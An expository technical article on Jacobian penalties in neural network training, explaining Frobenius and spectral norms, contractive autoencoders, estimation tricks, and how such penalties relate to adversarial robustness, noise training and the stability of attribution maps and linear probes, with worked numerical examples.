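# Jacobian penalties on neural network representations: effects on interpretability and adversarial robustness

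## What a Jacobian penalty is, and what it is hoped to improve

A Jacobian penalty is a term added to a neural network's training objective that grows with the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's internal activations or outputs with respect to its input. Training therefore favours activations or outputs that change slowly when the input changes a little. Researchers have used such penalties since the early 1990s, at first to improve accuracy on new data, later to learn features from unlabelled data, and since about 2014 to protect image classifiers against small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. With this last use, researchers also began to hope that a network with smoothly varying activations would be easier for people to understand.

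Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, hypothesised that a model with smooth input gradients and few extreme values in them should be both more interpretable and harder to attack. The gradient of a classifier's output with respect to the pixels is commonly used to explain a prediction, and many attacks follow the same gradient to find a damaging change to the input. A noisy gradient would therefore make the explanation less clear and the model easier to attack. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the gradient of the loss, which is different from penalising the Jacobian of hidden activations.

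### The Jacobian and its two norms

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and the activations between the input and the output are the hidden ones. Write $x$ for the input, say the 784 pixel values of a small image of a digit, and $h = f(x)$ for the activations of one hidden layer. The Jacobian $J$ of $f$ at $x$ has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input value, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial h_i / \partial x_j$. For a small change $\epsilon$ in the input,

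$$f(x + \epsilon) \approx f(x) + J\epsilon,$$

with an error that shrinks as the square of the length of $\epsilon$. Unless $f$ is linear, $J$ differs from one input to the next.

Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units, and suppose that at some input

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of length 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) moves the hidden activations by (0.05, 0). A step of the same length in the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) moves them by (0, 0.01). The two stretch factors, 5 and 1, are the singular values of $J$. The larger one is the spectral norm, and no small step is stretched by more than this factor. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + (-0.8)^2 + 0.6^2} = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. For every matrix, the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared singular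 values, which here is 25 + 1 = 26.

The mean squared stretch over all directions is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. Here that mean is 13, so a typical random step grows by a factor of about 3.6, while the worst step grows by a factor of 5. A matrix with both singular values equal to about 3.6 would have the same Frobenius norm and receive the same penalty in training, although its worst step would grow by a factor of only about 3.6.

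Most Jacobian penalties use the squared Frobenius norm because it is easy to compute and differentiate. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, treat it as a proxy for the spectral norm, which they consider infeasible to compute directly for this purpose. For a Jacobian of fixed size, the two norms are within a constant factor of each other, but penalizing one may still have a different effect from penalizing the other. Varga and colleagues point out that L1 and L2 penalties on weights are also within a constant factor of each other, yet lead to very different networks.

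### The contractive autoencoder

The standard example of a penalty on hidden activations comes from unsupervised learning. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which maps the input to a hidden code, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, trained such a network to minimise

$$\sum_{x} \Big( L\big(x, g(f(x))\big) + \lambda \, \|J_f(x)\|_F^2 \Big),$$

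where the sum runs over the training examples, $L$ is the reconstruction error (for instance the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction), $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the code with respect to the input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On its own, the penalty can be minimized by a useless encoder that gives every input the same code, since its Jacobian is zero everywhere. The reconstruction error prevents this because no decoder can rebuild different images from one code. The encoder could also divide its code by a thousand while the decoder multiplies it by a thousand, which would shrink the Jacobian without meaningfully changing the code. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by tying the weights, so that the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix and the encoder's weights cannot shrink without the decoder's shrinking too.

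The outcome of the compromise depends on the direction in which the input changes. Handwritten digits differ in slant, thickness and position, but hardly ever by random grey pixels. If the code ignored slant, the decoder would give neighbouring examples the same reconstruction and the error would rise. Ignoring random grey pixels would not raise the error in this way, so the penalty can reduce the code's sensitivity to them. The Jacobian should therefore have a few large singular values, along the directions in which the training data vary, and many small ones elsewhere, as Rifai and colleagues reported. The code stays sensitive to variations that are common in the data, but people may or may not find these meaningful. In the longer technical report on the method, *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) only hope that such algorithms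 might help to disentangle the factors behind the data. They work from the more modest hypothesis that a good representation of a likely input should stay stable under tiny perturbations of that input.

For a layer of sigmoid units the penalty has a simple formula. Unit $i$ computes $h_i = s(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ holds its weights, $b_i$ is a constant and $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $s$ is $s(1-s)$, so by the chain rule

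$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = h_i(1-h_i)\, W_{ij},$$

and squaring and adding over all entries gives

$$\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big(h_i(1-h_i)\big)^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2 .$$

Computing this costs about as much as computing the reconstruction error.

For a unit whose squared weight norm is 16, the contribution to the penalty is $0.25^2 \times 16 = 1.0$ at $h = 0.5$, but only $0.0475^2 \times 16$, or about 0.036, at $h = 0.95$. The penalty is smaller by a factor of nearly 28, without any reduction in the weights, because the sigmoid is flatter at $h = 0.95$. To get the same reduction at $h = 0.5$, training would have to bring the weight norm down from 4 to 0.76. Operating in this flat region is called saturation. It was common in the digit model of Rifai and colleagues, where about 86 per cent of units were below 0.05 or above 0.95 on an average example.

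A saturated unit's output still changes steeply for some inputs. If the unit has a weight norm of 4 and the input moves in the direction of its weight vector, the output rises from 0.05 to 0.95 over a distance of about 1.5 in input space. The penalty reflects this rise only if a training example lies within that region.

With other activation functions, the penalty can be lowered in different ways. For a linear encoder, it is exactly weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, and can be lowered only by shrinking the weights. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is 0 or 1. An active unit therefore adds its full squared weight norm to the penalty, and an inactive one adds nothing. Switching units off would lower the penalty, but the penalty's gradient does not directly drive this because, as Varga and colleagues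 note for piecewise linear networks, it is zero with respect to the biases, the constants $b_i$ that could turn a unit off.

Adding noise to the input during training has a related effect. To second order, Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives to the average loss, because the first-order term averages to zero. Rifai, Muller and colleagues show that for squared reconstruction error, this trace is the sum of $2\|J_{g \circ f}\|_F^2$ and a term that fades as the reconstruction improves. The noise therefore acts approximately as a Jacobian penalty on the reconstruction $g \circ f$, the encoder followed by the decoder. They preferred to penalise the code directly because they planned to discard the decoder and use the encoder as the first layer of a classifier.

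### What the penalty differentiates

The last layer of a classifier usually produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss compares these with the correct label. A penalty can act on the derivatives of the hidden activations, the logits, the probabilities or the loss, always with respect to the input.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian. Varga and colleagues also favour logits over probabilities, because the softmax can flatten gradients and weaken the training signal. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* uses a narrower penalty, which acts only on the slice of the Jacobian for the correct class's score. It contrasts this with the full Jacobian penalty,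 which the 2019 study describes as suppressing every entry of the matrix.

The oldest of these penalties, double backpropagation, applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It computes this gradient, then differentiates its size with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) described the method in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. They wanted small changes in an input to leave the output unchanged, so that a network would do better on a test set, and were not concerned with interpretability or adversarial attacks. According to Varga and colleagues, several groups, including their own, later reinvented the method independently.

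For the usual cross-entropy loss, Varga and colleagues prove that the loss gradient is a weighted combination of the rows of the logits' Jacobian $J_z$:

$$\nabla_x L = J_z^{\mathsf T}(p - y),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With three classes and an unsure prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where the first class is correct, $p - y$ has length 0.73. With a confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) it has length 0.024. The same Jacobian then yields a loss gradient thirty times smaller. A classifier can satisfy a loss penalty partly by being confidently right on its training examples, and its logits may stay as sensitive as before.

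A hidden layer's sensitivity to the input can differ greatly from that of the logits. By the chain rule, $J_z = A J_h$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the hidden layer and $A$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer. Later layers can cancel the changes in a very sensitive hidden layer or amplify the changes in an insensitive one. For example, dividing the weights and biases of a hidden layer in a ReLU classifier by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but makes the squared Frobenius norm of the hidden Jacobian a hundred times smaller. Tied weights prevented this rescaling in the contractive autoencoder, but in an ordinary classifier only another term in the objective, such as weight decay, discourages it. A low hidden-layer penalty therefore means little unless one also knows what the later layers do, and a result about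 logits or losses does not automatically apply to the hidden representation.

### Estimating the penalty in large networks

Automatic differentiation, as used to train networks, computes the gradient of one number at a time, so the exact Jacobian of ten logits takes ten backward passes. With a thousand image classes it takes a thousand, and a wide hidden layer may take more. Three approximations make the penalty practical to compute.

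One of them uses random projections. Draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with as many entries as there are outputs, say $C$, and differentiate the single number $v \cdot z$ with respect to the input. The result is $v^{\mathsf T} J$, which needs one backward pass. Averaged over random $v$, the matrix $vv^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity divided by $C$, so

$$C\; \mathbb{E}\,\|v^{\mathsf T} J\|^2 = \operatorname{Tr}(J^{\mathsf T} J) = \|J\|_F^2 .$$

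In the two-by-two example above, $v = (1, 0)$ gives an estimate of 2 × 25 = 50 and $v = (0, 1)$ gives 2 × 1 = 2. Each estimate is far off, but their average is the correct value, 26. Training averages these estimates over many examples, and Hoffman and colleagues found that, in batches of 100 images, a single projection per image gave almost the same model as the exact calculation. Training with this estimate took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on a small digit network, and about twice as long on a larger network for colour images. Double backpropagation has the same form, with $p - y$ in place of the random vector.

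A second approach compares activations at nearby points instead of computing derivatives. In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) draw five random points at a fixed distance from each training image and penalise the average absolute change of every neuron, including the logits. For a very small distance, a neuron's average change is proportional to the length of its row in the Jacobian, so this resembles a Jacobian penalty that uses row lengths instead of squared lengths. However, they used a distance of 20, a finite step, so the change depends on curvature as well as slope. Their definition of a neuron's sensitivity also divides by its mean activation, which would have made the measure immune to the rescaling trick, but the final penalty multiplies by the same mean activation and so removes this protection.

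The third approximation penalises each layer's Jacobian separately. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input, but judged that this would take too much computation. They instead penalised the sum of the norms of the Jacobians of each layer with respect to the previous one. The full Jacobian is the product of these layer Jacobians, and its Frobenius norm cannot exceed the product of theirs. Small factors therefore guarantee a small product, but they aren't necessary for one, because a layer can be sensitive in directions that the earlier layers never produce. The sum penalises that sensitivity too.

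*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026), a recent preprint, extends the sigmoid formula to other activation functions by replacing $h(1-h)$ with the slope of each layer's activation function and averaging over layers. Computing the penalty takes a few lines of code and no extra backward pass. Average accuracy over eight data sets was 76.70 per cent with the penalty and 76.27 per cent without a regulariser. The experiments included no adversarial perturbations.

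### Robustness, and three meanings of interpretability

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network fail. If a classifier correctly assigns class $c$ to the input $x$, an adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ for which the classifier assigns $x + \delta$ to a different class. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. Gu and Rigazio stress that a large enough perturbation can fool any classifier, so the sensible goal is to increase the size an attacker needs.

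Adversarial training pursues this goal directly. At each step it searches for a perturbation, within the limit, that raises the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

This objective contains no Jacobian, although the resulting networks may well be smoother. A Jacobian penalty measures slopes at the training points, whereas adversarial training searches for points with high loss some distance away. Moshe and colleagues suspect that this difference also matters for interpretability. They hypothesize that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret mainly because they resist *random* noise, and that resistance to the worst perturbation is less important. If so, a penalty tied to average sensitivity across directions could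 improve interpretability more than adversarial training does, even where it is the weaker defence.

Interpretability, unlike robustness, has no agreed form of test. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, calls a model interpretable if it explains its predictions in a form that humans can understand, and requires an explanation to give reliable information about the model's implicit decision rules. This definition is reasonable, but experimenters cannot measure it directly. They measure narrower properties instead, and a network may have one of these without the others.

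A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a network's frozen activations to predict a concept, such as whether a picture contains a wheel. If the probe predicts this accurately on pictures that were not used to train it, the layer represents wheels in an easily readable way, though the network may not use that information. A small Jacobian does not ensure that a probe will succeed, because a constant layer has a Jacobian of zero but contains no information about the input.

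A Jacobian penalty is hoped to make attribution maps more stable and faithful. An attribution map gives each input feature, often each pixel, a score for its contribution to an output. The simplest map is the input gradient. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the image and multiplies by the difference between the two. A map is stable if small changes to the image barely change it, and faithful if removing the highly scored features changes the prediction. Moshe and colleagues add low complexity as a criterion, meaning that a few features carry most of the score.

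A Jacobian penalty on the outputs acts directly on the gradients that these maps display, so it probably affects the maps, but it is less certain to improve them. Ross cautions that gradients far from a decision boundary can be too small to be informative, and a penalty shrinks them further. A saturated unit, which is nearly always close to 0 or 1, might be convenient for a probe as a yes-or-no feature, but its gradient is so small that a map shows almost nothing.

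**The computation breaks into few understandable parts.** To study the mechanism, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, or try to rewrite the activations in more intelligible units. A sparse autoencoder does such rewriting by learning a large dictionary of features from the activations of an already trained network and expressing each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. In an older usage, which the textbook chapter *Autoencoders* follows, the term covers any autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code. Both kinds rely on sparsity, but for different purposes. Rifai and colleagues link the older kind to contraction, observing that with sigmoid units, a code that is mostly near zero is mostly saturated, so its Jacobian is probably small even without a penalty on the Jacobian.

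Jacobians can also be used to analyze a network without penalizing them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a frozen physics model with a sparse autoencoder, linear probes and Jacobians. It computes the Jacobian $J$ of a prediction head's output with respect to a 256-dimensional hidden activation, then averages $J^{\mathsf T} J$ over 8,000 events. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix rank its eigenvectors, which are directions in activation space, by their effect on the output, and its trace is the mean squared Frobenius norm of $J$. The head depends on the directions with large eigenvalues, and shrinking all of those eigenvalues would only make it less responsive to the representation.

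## What smoothness guarantees in theory, and what it does not

A small hidden-layer Jacobian limits how far a small input change can move the output of a linear probe. Suppose the probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of hidden activations, and counts a concept as present when the score is positive. If the input changes by a vector $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$, the activations change by about $J\delta$. The length of $J\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$, and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. To first order, therefore,

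$$|w \cdot h(x+\delta) - w \cdot h(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \|w\| \, \|J\|_2 .$$

With $\|w\| = 2$ and a spectral norm of 5, a step of length 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.1. If the score starts at 0.3, only a step of length 0.03 or more can change the probe's prediction.

The bound holds for every probe with weights of that length, so it often overestimates the sensitivity of a particular probe. For example, the Jacobian with rows (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6) has a spectral norm of 5, but a probe that reads only the second unit has a sensitivity of $\|J^{\mathsf T} w\| = 1$.

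For steps that are not tiny, the bound depends on the largest spectral norm anywhere on the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, but a Jacobian penalty acts only at the training examples, and slopes can be quite different elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, measured the gradient of the loss during training and found that it shrank on the training images while it grew on the test images. A guarantee for all inputs requires a Lipschitz bound, a number $K$ such that the activations never move more than $K$ times as far as the input. Even then, the guarantee covers only stability, and a probe can be stable while giving the wrong answer.

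### Average noise and the worst perturbation

The probe bound depends on the Jacobian's spectral norm, but most penalties use the Frobenius norm, which determines only the mean squared effect of random steps. For example, Jacobians with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) receive the same penalty, and random steps have the same mean squared effect under both, but the worst-case step of a given size has twice as large an effect under the second.

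The gap can become much wider with more inputs. If the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, the worst step has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of a typical random step of the same size, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 values each, so the factor is about 55. A network can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that an attacker matches the sign of each coordinate's change to the gradient, so the effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

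They also show that ordinary networks start out with this weakness. A unit with $d$ inputs usually starts with weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. An attack that changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction then moves the unit by about $\varepsilon \, d/\sqrt{d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. They prove the same growth for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, and find it in trained networks when they enlarge CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels. Stronger regularisation weakened the growth and eventually removed it.

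A Frobenius penalty offers some worst-case protection because the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. If training reduces the Frobenius norm to 0.1, a small change in the input changes the representation by at most about a tenth as much. In a contractive autoencoder, however, the reconstruction error keeps a few singular values large, so the spectrum looks more like (2, 0, 0, 0) than (1, 1, 1, 1). The perturbations that change such a code most should lie along directions in which the data vary, such as the slant of a digit. A person may recognise these more easily than a pattern of scattered pixels, but the penalty does not make them harmless.

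### The rescaling loophole

Rescaling can lower the hidden-layer penalty without changing a probe's output, just as it can with a classifier's output. If the activations shrink by a factor of 10 and the probe's weights grow by the same factor, the penalty falls by a factor of 100, but the score $w \cdot h$ and the product $\|w\|\,\|J\|_2$ in the bound stay the same. A lower penalty is therefore not evidence of a more stable read-out unless the scale of the activations is fixed.

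In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) examined Chroma-VAE, an earlier method that tries to keep shortcuts out of one part of a learned representation. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data by accident, such as a background colour that happens to go with a certain digit. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the supposedly clean part was robust to the shortcuts, but most of this robustness disappeared when they replaced it with logistic regression or a small neural network. They attribute this to Chroma-VAE having only scaled the shortcut features down. Nearest-neighbour methods compare distances, which small features hardly affect, while a classifier with learned weights can scale those features up again.

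The same applies to probes. If the penalty shrinks a concept's representation, a probe with no limit on its weights detects the concept as well as before, but a probe trained with weight decay may miss it because detecting it would require large weights. Two researchers who test the same layer with different probes could then disagree about whether the penalty had erased the concept.

There are several ways to close the loophole:

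- Tied weights, as in the contractive autoencoder, work only where the network has a decoder to tie.
- Normalised activations fix the scale directly. If each activation is divided by its standard deviation over the data before the Jacobian is computed, shrinking the layer no longer lowers the penalty. The penalty then compares a unit's response to a small step with its ordinary variation across the data.
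- A penalty on the logits leaves no later layer to undo the shrinkage. Halving all logits would still halve their Jacobian without changing any predicted class, but it would make correct predictions less confident and so usually raise the loss.

Another option is to choose a measure of robustness that rescaling cannot change. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, estimate the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary as

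$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j\|},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of the predicted class and $z_j$ that of another class. If the predicted class leads by 4 and the gradient of the difference has length 8, the estimated distance is 0.5. Halving the logits gives 2/4, which is again 0.5. The formula is exact for linear classifiers. For a ReLU network it is exact if the linear region around $x$ reaches as far as the boundary, which Etmann and colleagues say is typically not the case.

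Rifai and colleagues recognised that contracting all distances by the same factor would only change the code's scale, so they measured the ratio of distance in the code to distance in the input for pairs of points at different separations. In the contractive autoencoder, this ratio at first rose with separation, up to roughly the greatest distance between two training examples, so the code contracted the area immediately around each example more than the space between examples. In most of the other models they tested, the ratio fell from the start. Uniform rescaling cannot produce such a rise, so the penalty did more than shrink the code.

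Moving the penalty to the outputs has a disadvantage for interpretability. Later layers can cancel the changes in an unstable hidden layer, as Martnishn also points out, so the output Jacobian may be small while a probe on that layer is still unstable.

### Which information the penalty removes

The balance between penalty and reconstruction can be solved exactly for a linear autoencoder with tied weights. Consider one direction of the input, along which the data have mean zero and variance $v$. The encoder multiplies the input by a weight $a$ and the decoder multiplies the code by $a$ again, so the reconstruction is $u$ times the input, with $u = a^2$. The mean squared reconstruction error is $v(1-u)^2$. The Jacobian of the code is $a$, so the penalty is $\lambda u$, and training minimises

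$$v(1-u)^2 + \lambda u .$$

Setting the derivative $-2v(1-u) + \lambda$ to zero gives

$$u = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v},$$

as long as this is positive. When $v$ is below $\lambda/2$, the minimum lies at $u = 0$ and the code ignores the direction completely.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.1. A direction of variance 1 has $u = 0.9$, one of variance 0.2 has $u = 0.5$, and one of variance 0.05 falls below the threshold and is dropped. If the code has enough units, the same formula applies separately to each principal direction of the data.

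This is how the penalty removes noise, but it also removes meaningful concepts that have low variance. Suppose a hairline fracture moves an X-ray image by 2 units along some direction, but only one image in a hundred shows a fracture. The variance along this direction is then $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 4$, or about 0.04, and the code drops that direction. Differences in exposure, with a variance of 1, survive almost intact, although a doctor would care much more about the fracture. Rifai and colleagues describe the strongly contracted directions as those in which variation is small *or rare*.

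The threshold is exact only for the linear case. A sigmoid unit can keep a two-valued concept with little penalty if the two groups of examples lie far apart, because both groups can then fall on flat parts of the curve. In a classifier, the classification loss replaces the reconstruction error and preserves whatever helps predict the labels. A concept that varies widely but has no bearing on the labels may then be lost, which matters when probing a classifier for concepts it was not trained on.

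In *Noise & Pattern*, Bauer and Müller (2025) train an autoencoder to find defects in photographs of manufactured goods. They argue that pulling the Jacobian towards zero conflicts with faithful reconstruction, so they pull the Jacobian of the reconstruction towards the identity matrix instead. In the one-direction example, this replaces $\lambda u$ with $\lambda(1-u)^2$, whose minimum is $u = 1$ for every variance, so the penalty removes neither the fracture nor the noise. The autoencoder learns to remove defects in a separate part of training, where it repairs artificially damaged images.

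Pal and colleagues instead penalise sensitivity in some directions more than others, to make the classifier rely less on shortcuts. They add noise to each dimension of a learned code in proportion to that dimension's correlation with the label. They prove that for small noise this penalises the classifier's squared sensitivity to each dimension, weighted by the squared correlation, together with a curvature term. The method assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than genuine features do, so someone still has to judge whether this holds for a given dataset.

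A linear probe may be unable to read a concept even when the representation preserves the information about it. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept is "the two signs agree". A code that copies the input loses nothing and is perfectly smooth, with a constant Jacobian and no curvature. But no straight line separates the first and last points from the other two, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. Adding a third hidden unit that computes $x_1 x_2$ would make the concept linearly readable. This unit's gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, whose squared length is 2 at each of the four points, so adding it doubles the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm from 2 to 4. The penalty therefore discourages this unit, but only weakly, since the network could make the unit's output ten times smaller and the probe could compensate with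 a larger weight.

### Curvature and the stability of attribution maps

An attribution map based on the input gradient changes when the gradient changes, and the rate of that change is a second derivative, so small first derivatives do not ensure a stable map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed how unstable maps can be in an image classifier with ordinary training. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers took 100 photographs and searched for small changes that would make the map of one photograph resemble the map of another. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a picture of a cat. The pictures looked almost the same after the changes, the predicted class never changed, and the output probabilities typically moved by about a thousandth.

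A function of two inputs is enough to reproduce the effect. Let

$$g(x_1, x_2) = a\,(x_1 + 50\,x_2^2), \qquad \nabla g = a\,(1,\; 100\,x_2).$$

At (0, 0) the gradient is $(a, 0)$, so the map assigns the whole score to the first input. At (0, 0.01) it is $(a, a)$, so both inputs score equally. The output has changed by only $0.005a$, and moving $x_1$ by −0.005 would cancel that change. A penalty could reduce $a$ from 1 to 0.001, making all gradients a thousand times smaller, and the map would still turn by 45 degrees over the same distance. The raw gradient values would change less, but people usually look at relative scores, and Dombrowski and colleagues normalise their maps before comparing them.

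Their theorem makes this precise for the normalised gradient $n = \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|$. If two inputs $p$ and $q$ give the same output, then

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\kappa_{\max}| \; d(p, q),$$

where $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface of constant output, and $\kappa_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of that surface nearby. The curvature equals the second derivatives along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. In the example it is $100a/a = 100$ at the origin. A penalty that reduces the gradient more than the second derivatives therefore *raises* the curvature and weakens the bound.

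In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the gradient changes only at kinks where units switch on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version whose parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is, and proved an upper bound on the curvature that is proportional to $\beta$. Computing explanation maps with a low $\beta$ restored the original maps of manipulated images and made new manipulations harder. This smooths the explanation but does not change the trained network, so the maps may become more stable without the predictions becoming more robust.

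A Jacobian penalty could also help attribution maps by reducing gradients in directions in which the data do not vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) considers data that lie on a surface of lower dimension than the input space. A function on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen derivatives at right angles to it, so two networks can give the same outputs on all realistic inputs and have completely different gradient maps. For example, if the data all have $x_2 = 0$, the functions $x_1$ and $x_1 + 7x_2$ are equal on the data, but the second has the gradient (1, 7) and a map dominated by an input that never varies. The ordinary training loss is the same for both functions, but a Jacobian penalty on the outputs is 1 for the first and 50 for the second, so it favours the function whose map gives no weight to the irrelevant input.

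### Training with random noise

The link between input noise and a Jacobian penalty extends beyond autoencoders. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived it for network outputs in general, using a Taylor expansion. Let $y(x)$ be a single output, $t$ its target, and $\xi$ noise with mean zero and independent components of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \nabla y \cdot \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\mathsf T} H \xi ,$$

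where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $y$. Subtracting $t$, squaring, and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in $\xi$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\|\nabla y\|^2 + (y-t)\operatorname{Tr} H\Big).$$

The first term in the large brackets is the Jacobian penalty. The second mixes curvature with the prediction error and can be negative, so it would be unsuitable as a penalty by itself.

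Bishop showed why the second term can be dropped. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the output that minimises the squared error is the average target for each input, and small noise shifts this output only by order $\sigma^2$. The errors $y - t$ therefore nearly cancel when averaged over the targets, even if individual errors are large, so the curvature term contributes only at order $\sigma^4$. The equivalence applies at the minimum of the objective, so it need not hold early in training or for a network too small to fit the data.

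The penalty formula is also accurate only when the noise is small. For example, suppose $y = x^2$, with input $x = 1$ and target $t = 1$. The gradient is 2, so the formula predicts an average squared error of $4\sigma^2$. For Gaussian noise, the exact value is $4\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the predicted and exact values are 0.04 and 0.0403, but at $\sigma = 1$ they are 4 and 7.

For a sigmoid output trained with cross-entropy, Bishop obtains the penalty $\|\nabla y\|^2 / (y(1-y))$, apart from a constant factor. In terms of the logit $z$, this is $y(1-y)\|\nabla z\|^2$. The weight $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.02 for a prediction of 0.98, so training with noise does little to flatten the logits of a confident classifier. Penalties on the loss gradient also do little in this case.

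Bishop's result is about outputs, and noise that leaves the output unchanged may still disturb a hidden layer. To penalise the hidden Jacobian through noise, one can compare the activations with and without it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\xi) - h(x)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2 \|J_h\|_F^2 .$$

This expression contains no target, so it has no error term to cancel. Pal and colleagues use an expression of this form, but they compare the classifier's outputs for a clean code and a noisy code.

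### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

If the perturbation is the worst one instead of a random one, the Taylor expansion leads to a different penalty. For an attack of length at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L\| ,$$

because the most damaging small step points along the gradient. The type of attack determines which norm appears. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the best small step is that of the fast gradient sign method, and the norm becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that, for small $\varepsilon$, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images amounts to adding $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|$ to the loss.

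Double backpropagation usually penalises the squared norm of the gradient, which corresponds to a slightly different attacker. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) covers such cases by letting the attacker pay a cost for the perturbation. If the cost is $\|\delta\|^2/(2c)$, the best the attacker can achieve to first order is

$$\max_\delta \Big( \nabla_x L \cdot \delta - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2c} \Big) = \frac{c}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|^2 .$$

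The squared penalty thus approximates training against an attacker with no fixed limit who takes longer steps where the loss is steeper.

Neither result concerns the hidden representation. The corresponding attack on a hidden layer would be the step of size $\varepsilon$ that moves the activations furthest, which to first order is a distance of $\varepsilon\|J_h\|_2$. Training against this worst case therefore corresponds to penalizing the spectral norm of $J_h$, while training with random noise corresponds to penalizing its Frobenius norm.

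Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and the matching gradient penalty gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability over a range of strengths, even when the attack took several steps. But these attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels. The result is good evidence that the approximation holds for perturbations of that size, but it doesn't show whether it holds for larger ones.

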